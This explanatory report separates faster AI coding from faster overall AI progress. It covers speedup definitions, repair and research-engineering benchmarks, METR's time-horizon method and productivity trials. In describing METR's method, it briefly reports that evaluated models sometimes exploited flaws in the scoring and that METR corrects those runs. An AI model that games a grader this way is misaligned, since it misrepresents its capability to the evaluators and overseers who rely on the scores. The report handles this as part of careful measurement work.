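# Telling faster AI coding apart from faster AI progress in capability assessments

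## From a repaired bug to a better model: the steps between coding and AI progress

AI research and development is the work of building AI models and improving on them. It includes searching for better training methods, writing the software that implements them, running experiments to compare them, and carrying out the long computer runs that produce a finished model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build the most capable models. These models have become good at programming, and the companies use them to build their successors. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) observe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that make them.

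Capability assessments are the tests and estimates that companies, outside evaluators and governments use to judge what a model can do. People use them to forecast how fast AI will advance and to decide which safeguards a model needs. Coding gains tend to show up early in these assessments because a computer can check code by running tests on it. But a coding gain speeds up AI progress only after several further steps, and some of the gain can be lost at each one. How much is lost depends on what else the model can do and on factors that have little to do with the model, such as how many chips the company has.

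### What the work consists of

Suppose a team wants its next language model to handle long documents better. The team first picks one change to try from the dozens that colleagues have proposed. It then designs an experiment, deciding how small a model will do for a first trial, which texts to train it on, and what result would count as success. Next, it writes the code for the change itself, for preparing the texts, and for a test that scores the outcome. The team launches the training run and monitors it, since runs can crash, stall, or go wrong without an obvious error. Once the results are in, someone must judge whether the improvement is real or a fluke of that one run. The team drops many ideas at this point. The rest go through larger trials, and the company builds the few that succeed into the main training run for its next model, which can take three months or more, as Chan and colleagues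 note.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) puts writing and debugging code under experiment design, and treats choosing ideas, running experiments and analysing results as separate stages. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, is named after a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs. It sorts more than sixty AI R&D tasks into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Code and datasets fall under "build". But researchers also write code when they restart a failed run or plot a result, so coding is hard to separate from the other stages.

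Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a simpler distinction, between engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The distinction between well-specified tasks and research judgement is similar, but matters more for assessments. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can check quickly. A repair task, which involves fixing a fault in an existing program so that its automatic tests pass, is about as well specified as a task can be. Research judgement is at the opposite extreme, and involves choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results where feedback is slow or unclear.

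Researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on research judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a process in which a failure at any one step can hold up all the others. It predicts that the tasks AI handles worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Anthropic gives more weight to routine work, arguing that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, and fixing it. If Anthropic is right, a model that fixes what breaks is doing more of the research than the word "coding" suggests.

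### Experiment compute and training compute

Besides people and code, AI research needs compute, the field's word for computing power. A company uses experiment compute to try out research ideas and training compute to train the models themselves. The calculation is often the same, so the two are distinguished by purpose. A team that trains a small model to test an idea is using experiment compute, because it will keep the lesson and discard the model. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive exploration that also includes trial runs at various scales, the production of artificial training data, and models that the company never releases.

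Experiment compute limits how quickly researchers can find out which of their ideas work, and researchers' labour limits how much that compute can achieve. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers need chips to learn which of their ideas are good, and that without researchers there is nothing worth running on the chips.

Training compute improves models more directly. A company can keep its methods the same, train on five times as many chips, and get a better model without any help from AI programmers. An analyst who sees a better model therefore has to find out how much of the improvement came from the extra compute. Companies can also shift chips between the two uses, and the AI agents that now do research work need chips too, so the division may change from year to year.

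### Four speedups that people confuse

An employee who reports that AI has made the company "four times faster" could mean any of four things.

| Quantity | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speedup | The factor by which AI cuts the time a given piece of coding takes | How much of the job is coding, and whether the code was worth writing |
| Researcher uplift | The factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it | Whether they have the experiment compute to test their extra ideas |
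| Research speedup | The factor by which progress in methods and algorithms quickens because of AI, at a fixed level of experiment compute | What growth in training compute contributes |
| Overall progress speedup | The factor by which frontier models improve faster, counting both better methods and growth in training compute | Whether AI or something else caused the change |

Coding speedup is the time a given piece of work used to take divided by the time it takes now. If a job used to take ten hours and now takes two, the speedup is five. This doesn't measure the value of the work, so METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, separated speed from value in a survey of AI users. When coding is faster, people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and the hours they save on those tasks overstate what they gain.

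Researcher uplift can be defined with a thought experiment from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about one of Anthropic's models. In it, a company can either keep its AI tools or give them up in exchange for staff who do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. Researcher uplift, which the essay calls serial labour acceleration, is the value of X at which the company would have no preference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the same idea as a bubble in which time runs faster, so that at an uplift of ten, researchers live through ten days for every day outside.

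Having the existing staff work ten times as fast is worth far more than having ten times the staff, because the extra people would duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's answers. It also differs from doing last week's work in a tenth of the time it would have taken without AI, since without AI the staff would have chosen different work.

Companies can count lines of code per person most easily, but that count is not one of the four. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses it as evidence to estimate researcher uplift, which requires assumptions about how much of a researcher's job is coding and how good the extra code is.

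The last two quantities in the table compare rates of improvement, so better methods and bigger training runs have to be measured on one scale. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses "effective compute", the factor by which developers would have had to scale up an older model's compute, with the methods of its day, to match a newer model. If the newer model used twice the training compute, and its methods needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold. The overall progress speedup is how many times faster effective compute now grows, so a company whose effective compute once grew tenfold in a year and now grows tenfold in six months has a speedup of two.

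### One kind of repair, followed to the end

A training codebase is the software that feeds data to a model in training, spreads the work across thousands of chips, saves the results and scores them. Faults in it are common and expensive. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have needed two or three days.

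Suppose a new model becomes good at repairs of this kind in general. This speeds up daily coding only if the bugs in the company's own code resemble those the model repaired well in tests. Somebody also has to notice the bug. A program that feeds the same documents twice to a model in training may run without crashing and pass every automatic test, yet still leave that model worse. Finally, staff must spend less time checking the repair than they would have spent making it.

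Faster repairs help researchers achieve more only if repairs took up a significant share of their time and the hours saved go to useful work. As a hypothetical example, suppose every researcher works fifty hours a week, ten of them on repairs, and the model cuts those ten hours to two, a coding speedup of five. The same work now takes forty-two hours, so researcher uplift is 50/42, or about 1.19. Even if the model made every repair instantly and perfectly, uplift would be only 1.25, because the other forty hours of work remain.

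The spare eight hours help methods improve faster if the researchers have more ideas worth testing and the chips to test them on. If experiments are already waiting for chips, extra code mostly lengthens the queue. Repairs also save experiment compute that crashed jobs would have wasted, so a company with fewer crashes gets more results from the same chips. Hours of labour don't capture this benefit. Leaving it aside, an uplift of 1.19 gives a research speedup of about 1.10 under Redwood Research's rough weights for labour and experiment compute.

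Better methods make the next model arrive sooner or perform better only if they are used to build it. An improvement that works in a small trial can disappear at full scale. It also has to be ready before the main training run begins, unless developers can add it afterwards. That run takes months, and faster repairs shorten it only where faults would have delayed it. Part of AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which better debugging does little to speed up. Redwood Research puts that share at about a third. Once it is included, a fivefold speedup in debugging speeds up the company's overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.07, or 7%.

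Those small figures apply to a narrow skill. A model that also monitors runs, analyses results and suggests the next experiment reduces the other forty hours too, so the ceiling of 1.25 no longer applies and the effect on overall progress can be large. Starting from a doubling of overall progress, Cotra infers a researcher uplift of around ten, with wide uncertainty. A doubling is plausible, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was responsible for much of the change (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

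A stronger model can also speed up work on its successor. A company can use the model on its own code almost as soon as it exists, and the model will repair more faults and perhaps take over more of the research. But the easy improvements are found first, and each new one takes more effort to find than the last. A single gain in coding may therefore speed up research only temporarily, while a series of gains, each building on the one before, could keep it accelerating.

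### The two possible errors

When scores on repair tasks rise sharply, an analyst may wrongly conclude that AI as a whole is improving faster. Epoch AI cautions against this inference because companies have deliberately targeted programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. A forecast based on this error puts the arrival of powerful AI too early. Companies and governments that act on it may direct scarce safety effort to the wrong models, and people will take the next warning less seriously.

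The opposite error is to dismiss a real acceleration in AI progress as only faster coding. The analyst correctly notes that code is only part of research, but misses that the gain has already led to better methods and better models. The analyst then predicts advances later than they will happen, and the error grows each month that the acceleration feeds on itself. As a result, safeguards can arrive after the models that needed them. This is a current concern because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic's models as of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

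## What coding and repair tests measure

Most of the evidence that AI has become better at coding comes from tests that a computer can grade. These tests are easy to repeat, and their results leave little room for dispute. But they cover work that someone has already specified, and they often check only part of what makes that work useful. How much we can infer about AI progress from a rising score depends on what the tests leave out and whether models are improving at that too.

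### How a repair benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. SWE-bench, which university researchers published in 2023, is the best-known benchmark of repair tasks. Its tasks come from open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and suggest changes to. Each program has a repository, which stores its files and a record of past changes. Users report faults in written notes called issues. A programmer with a fix submits it as a pull request, and the maintainers, who are responsible for the program, either merge it or ask for changes.

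SWE-bench builds each task from an old pull request that resolved an issue and added new tests. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it was just before the fix, but not the new tests. It searches the files, edits the code and submits its changes as a patch. A grading program applies the patch, without anyone reading it, and runs two sets of tests. Tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it check whether the fault is gone, while tests that passed all along check whether the patch has broken something else. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

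Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, counts 2,294 problems from 12 repositories in the full SWE-bench benchmark. Of these, 850 come from Django, a toolkit for building websites, so a model that knows Django well has an advantage on more than a third of them. AI companies have mostly reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI released in August 2024 after people checked them for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

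### Whether maintainers would accept the repairs

A patch that passes the hidden tests fixes the fault in the cases those tests cover. It may still be clumsy, break the project's conventions, or fail in an untested case. To measure how often such problems matter, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench repositories (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review AI patches as if deciding whether to merge them.

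Maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The automatic tests had passed 265 of these patches and failed 31. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. Because maintainers are inconsistent, METR also included 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those. METR therefore divided each model's score by 68%, so a model with acceptable patches for 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

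Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the share of tasks with an acceptable patch was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejections concerned only style, but other patches broke unrelated code or didn't solve the reported problem.

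These results don't show that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after the maintainers' comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, although METR helped the models by telling them to overlook missing tests. The human versions of the repairs changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large changes. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

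A constant gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers would do little harm to estimates of the speed of progress. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing patches, a model with twice as many passing patches would still produce twice as many acceptable repairs. A widening gap, however, would make repair scores exaggerate the rate of improvement. The gap is well established, but the evidence that it is widening is weak. METR found that acceptable repairs rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field when they came out, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend was in the opposite direction.

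Maintainers' decisions can also hide progress. The share of acceptable patches hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But with the later model, many patches that would previously have failed the automatic tests passed them and fell short only on code quality, which is much easier to fix.

### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting it. It audited the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of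 them and solved every other task would score about 84%, which left the best models little room to improve.

The other problem was contamination, which means that the tasks or their answers were in a model's training data. The repositories are public, and developers train models on large amounts of public text and code. Because contamination can raise a score without any gain in skill, and flawed tests can hold a score down as skill improves, an analyst can't tell from a jump or plateau in the score alone whether the models' skill has changed.

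OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The software company Tessl describes it as a set of 1,865 longer tasks by researchers at Scale AI, who used commercial code and a held-out collection as well as public repositories to limit contamination. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. One cause is that these benchmarks use tests from pull requests, which check one particular change and were written by programmers who had often discussed the details at length. A model that sees only the issue may write a good solution that differs in some detail the tests require.

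### Tests of research engineering

Three other benchmarks go beyond repairs and test the building and running of machine-learning experiments.

METR released RE-Bench in 2024. It has seven tasks, such as making a piece of chip software run faster, or using small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger one. Each task starts with a solution that works poorly, and the model or person has several hours and some powerful chips to improve it. They can measure their progress as they go. METR scores the result on a scale where the starting solution gets 0 and a strong expert solution gets 1. In the original comparison, the best AI systems outscored human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored higher when both had much longer.

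OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model. The AI model trains a predictor on the contest data, and the grader compares the predictor's accuracy with the human entrants' results. PaperBench (2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether models can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code. This task is too large for a single pass-or-fail test, so OpenAI worked with the papers' authors to divide it into more than 8,000 small requirements, and a language model checks whether each is met.

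All three reward a model for using the result of one experiment to decide on the next, which repair tasks mostly don't do. A model that keeps adjusting an idea that doesn't work will score badly. But none of them tests the choice of research question. Kaggle supplies the data and the measure of success, and a published paper shows in advance that the method works.

The NanoGPT Speedrun is a newer test that comes closer to research with practical value. Entrants in this public competition try to train a small language model to a set quality in as little time as possible. A faster way to train a small model is a research result, even if it may not work on a large one. METR uses a constrained version, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, largely because of Mythos 5.2's results on this task. METR also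 thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the new model could fully automate AI R&D.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, and each benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. METR proposed a scale that partly avoids these problems in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The scale measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

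The calculation starts with a collection of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a version with 228 tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they range from very short jobs to the research problems of RE-Bench. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the remaining steps.

1. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that very slow attempts affect less. Where there are no reliable timings, METR uses estimates.
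2. The model attempts each task six times. METR looks for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring, and corrects their scores.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

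The curve in step 3 can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Take a hypothetical model with a horizon of 10 hours and a b of 0.86. It would complete about 23% of 40-hour tasks. It would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about two hours, a fifth of its horizon.

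A horizon of 10 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. On the tasks it completes, the model is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every 10-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and among tasks of roughly that length it always completed a third, always failed a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people whose times METR uses are new to each task. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, who needs longer than someone who already knows the project.

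### How reliable the horizons are

METR's time horizon estimates are weakest for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the January version that take eight hours or more. The best model it measured then, Claude Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

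The choice of tasks and of statistical model also affects the results. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time for the same models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

Two outsiders have tested the method more broadly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. Systematic errors of a realistic size could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, which leaves the trend unchanged. An error that grows with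 task length could make the doubling time wrong, for example if METR had hired stronger people for its harder tasks. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Without this assumption, Fithian found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as thirty-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's estimates put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at an hour, so models passed through the easier range between those releases. Some of the rapid growth before 2025 may come from the similar difficulty of short tasks. This can't explain growth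 since then, because Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty rises much as METR assumed.

### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published new results with harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones, and some are more open-ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours (more than three working days) on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

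A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. In January, METR had calculated 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. The new figure falls between these, so it confirms that progress is fast but does not show that it has accelerated again.

METR also compared models directly with skilled people. Kinniment and colleagues report that the models usually matched or beat them on coding and optimisation tasks, where the aim is to make something run faster or score higher. This evidence doesn't depend on the shape of a fitted curve. It also removes a reservation about the older results, because the experts who attempted RE-Bench in 2024 still outperformed the models when they had enough time.

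Results were weaker on tasks that need judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. No automatic test can recognise a useful evaluation, but METR's researchers can because they design evaluations themselves. They assessed the models' designs and, Newsroom America reports, found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Researchers need the same skill when they choose which proposals to test. In September, METR (2026) had already included a similar test, a collection of rated conceptual arguments, among its five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5.

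### Whether coding is pulling ahead of research judgement

One explanation for the difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader rewards the successful attempts so that the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Automatic tests can grade repair tasks, so a developer can run millions of attempts without involving a person. No automatic test can grade the choice of a research direction. Months may pass before anyone knows whether the choice was good, the outcome also depends on many other decisions, and nobody finds out what the rejected directions would have produced. The same effort therefore improves models more at coding and mathematics than at choosing research directions.

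Evaluators prefer tasks that a computer can grade, for the same practical reasons developers do, so benchmarks give too much weight to the skills that are easiest to train. Average scores can then rise faster than a model's usefulness across all the work of an AI company.

Results from real work fit this account. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks its employees assigned than on METR's original tasks.

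*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length METR's scale would predict for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. These predictions were converted from capability-index scores rather than measured by METR, so the exact ratios are uncertain. METR has warned that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and it expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude.

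However, progress can be equally fast in both settings despite a large difference in level. If horizons double every 3.6 months in both, a factor of 33 amounts to about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months. METR compared several other fields and found exponential trends similar to the one in software, but at different levels. Naam disputes that real work is keeping pace, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than such trends would predict. His objection matters more than the difference in level, because slower growth would make the delay keep getting longer. But it rests on four months of data from one company.

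Models are also getting better at some of the work that is hard to score. A year ago, METR's staff rated AI-designed evaluations as "clearly below the bar". Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. A count of useful evaluations would have missed this improvement, because the count stays at zero until one succeeds. The improvement suggests that training on checkable tasks carries over to this work to some extent, or that developers have found ways to train judgement more directly. PaperBench shows one possible way, by splitting a vague job into thousands of small checks. It is less clear how fast judgement is improving, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-score tasks to remain difficult to establish.

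Defenders of the coding evidence can also point out that much AI research is well specified. Researchers often want a model to train faster, use less memory or make fewer errors on a fixed set of texts, and they can measure each within hours or days. The speedrun is one such task. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from routine work, weak judgement would slow progress but not stop it.

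Someone still has to turn a broad aim into a measurable one, and models have had trouble with that step. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. If a person had chosen the measure first, the task would have been well specified, and the model might have done much better.

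## Productivity in practice: trials, code records and surveys

A model can improve greatly on benchmarks without saving programmers much time, because at work they also have to choose the problem, explain it to the model, check the code it returns and maintain that code. It can also save them time on things that hardly matter. Researchers have studied how much of the gain becomes useful work by running trials on real tasks, following code from first draft to finished product, and surveying people about what they gain.

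### METR's two trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks people do with AI, so they can't make AI look good by using it only on the easy ones. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with the tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen programmers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmers could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

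The tasks took 19% longer with AI, which is a coding speedup of about 0.84x. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Economists had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%.

The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't inflate the result by writing longer code or splitting one job into several. Studies that count lines or pull requests lack this protection. But the trial was small, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers reported their own working times, and only 44% had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five of 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They did not conclude that AI slows programmers down in general, because many of these five causes were particular to the setting, such as very high standards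 for code.

The 19% figure is out of date as a measure of today's tools. The gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what their recorded times showed still matters, because it casts doubt on every survey that asks people to estimate their own gain.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had cut task times by 18% for the ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial. The confidence interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, the cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on task times in either group.

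METR thinks even these estimates are probably too low. More programmers refused to take part this time because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One mentioned avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

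A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and cuts the other five to 24 minutes each, so the total falls from 20 hours to 12, or by 40%. If the programmer keeps four of the quick ones out of the trial, the remaining six take 12 hours by hand and 10.4 with AI, so the measured saving is only 13%.

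Selection affected only a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the error, but METR was probably missing the people who use AI most. In addition, one participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to manual work. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and had trouble saying how long each task took. METR believes that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but describes its data as "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase".

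### From lines of code to released software

Trials of single tasks can't show what happens to the code afterwards. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site, with Microsoft's data on which of them used its AI tools.

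The study compared three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a person types. Interactive agents edit files and run code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take an assignment and return a finished proposal. The table shows how much each raised a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | What the study counts | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
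|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3× |
| Files | Different files edited | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9× |
| Commits | Sets of related changes, saved with a description | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | Proposals to add changes to a project | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5× |
| Projects | Different repositories worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5× |
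| Releases | Packaged versions for users | +10% | +20% | none | 1.3× |

A developer with all three tools would make about 180% more commits, but work on only 50% more projects and issue 30% more releases. Each of these figures is the sum of three separate estimates. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other two from people who adopted agents in 2025, so no single group of developers showed the whole gain.

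Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that each stage requires. Someone must fit the new lines into a working file, review the pull request, and decide that a version is ready to release. Their model describes how a gain passes from one stage to the next:

G(next) = [θ · G^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

G is the factor by which output has risen at one stage, and θ is the weight of that output in the next stage, with the remaining weight on human effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With these values, a 3.28-fold rise in lines becomes a 1.54-fold rise in files, 1.30-fold in commits and, three stages later, 1.09-fold in releases. The measured rises were 1.51-fold, 1.36-fold and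 1.10-fold. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files only 1.59-fold, because extra code is a poor substitute for human effort.

The same settings fail for agents. Interactive agents raised the number of files 2.87-fold, far above that ceiling. Demirer and colleagues say this is because agents also do part of the work at later stages, and autonomous agents open pull requests themselves. So the losses between stages shrink as tools take over more stages, although nobody had automated the final decision to release.

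Developers chose when to adopt AI, and may have done so at the start of a busy period. To allow for this, Demirer and colleagues compared each adopter with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier. They also measured the effect of adopting two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for interactive agents. A busy period could therefore explain only a modest part of the gain in commits.

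The averages call for more caution because they weight each developer's percentage gain equally. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Full-time engineers at AI companies probably resemble the most active quarter.

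The figure for releases is the least certain. Most developers had issued none before adopting AI, so the study had to exclude them at this stage. Among those who remained, releases rose by 29% for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but by about 1% or less for users of the other two agents, with wide margins of error. A count of releases also does not measure any increase in what each release contains.

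Some software gets no users after release. New apps in Apple's store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. Total ratings for each month's new apps didn't rise, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet. A lack of public users matters less to an AI company, which writes much of its code for its own use. The study doesn't cover internal software, but reviewing and testing it also takes human effort.

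### Task substitution

The apps that nobody uses are an extreme case of task substitution, which means using AI for work that wasn't worth doing without it. To show how much this can make time savings overstate value, METR (2026) describes an engineer who divides an eight-hour day between documents and pull requests.

In METR's more extreme example, without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. The engineer needs a balance of the two, so METR measures the value of a day as the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests. The best plan is to spend four hours on each, which produces 4 documents and 0.8 pull requests. AI then cuts the time for a pull request to one hour, a fivefold coding speedup. The best plan is still to spend four hours on each, but the engineer now produces 4 documents and 4 pull requests.

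The engineer's productivity gain depends on how it is measured. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a factor of 1.67. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a factor of 3. The value of a day's work has risen from 1.79 to 4, a factor of 2.24. A manager who asks "how long would this have taken you without AI?" will get the factor of 3, which overstates the increase in value.

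Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general rule:

gain on old tasks ≤ gain in value ≤ gain on new tasks

This order holds when people choose their tasks to get the most value and know how much AI helps with each one. The programmers in METR's first trial misjudged this, thinking AI sped them up when it slowed them down. People who overrate AI can shift to tasks where it helps little, which can reverse the order.

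METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it so easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains a possible example. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in the company's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The company benefited from having fewer errors, but it didn't gain four years of work if nobody would otherwise have spent that long on the fixes.

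### Time saved, estimated from work records

Trials have become harder to run as people refuse to work without AI, so METR used records of its own staff's work to estimate how much AI sped them up. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven technical staff in January 2026. A language model used a summary of each transcript to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they had typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven staff.

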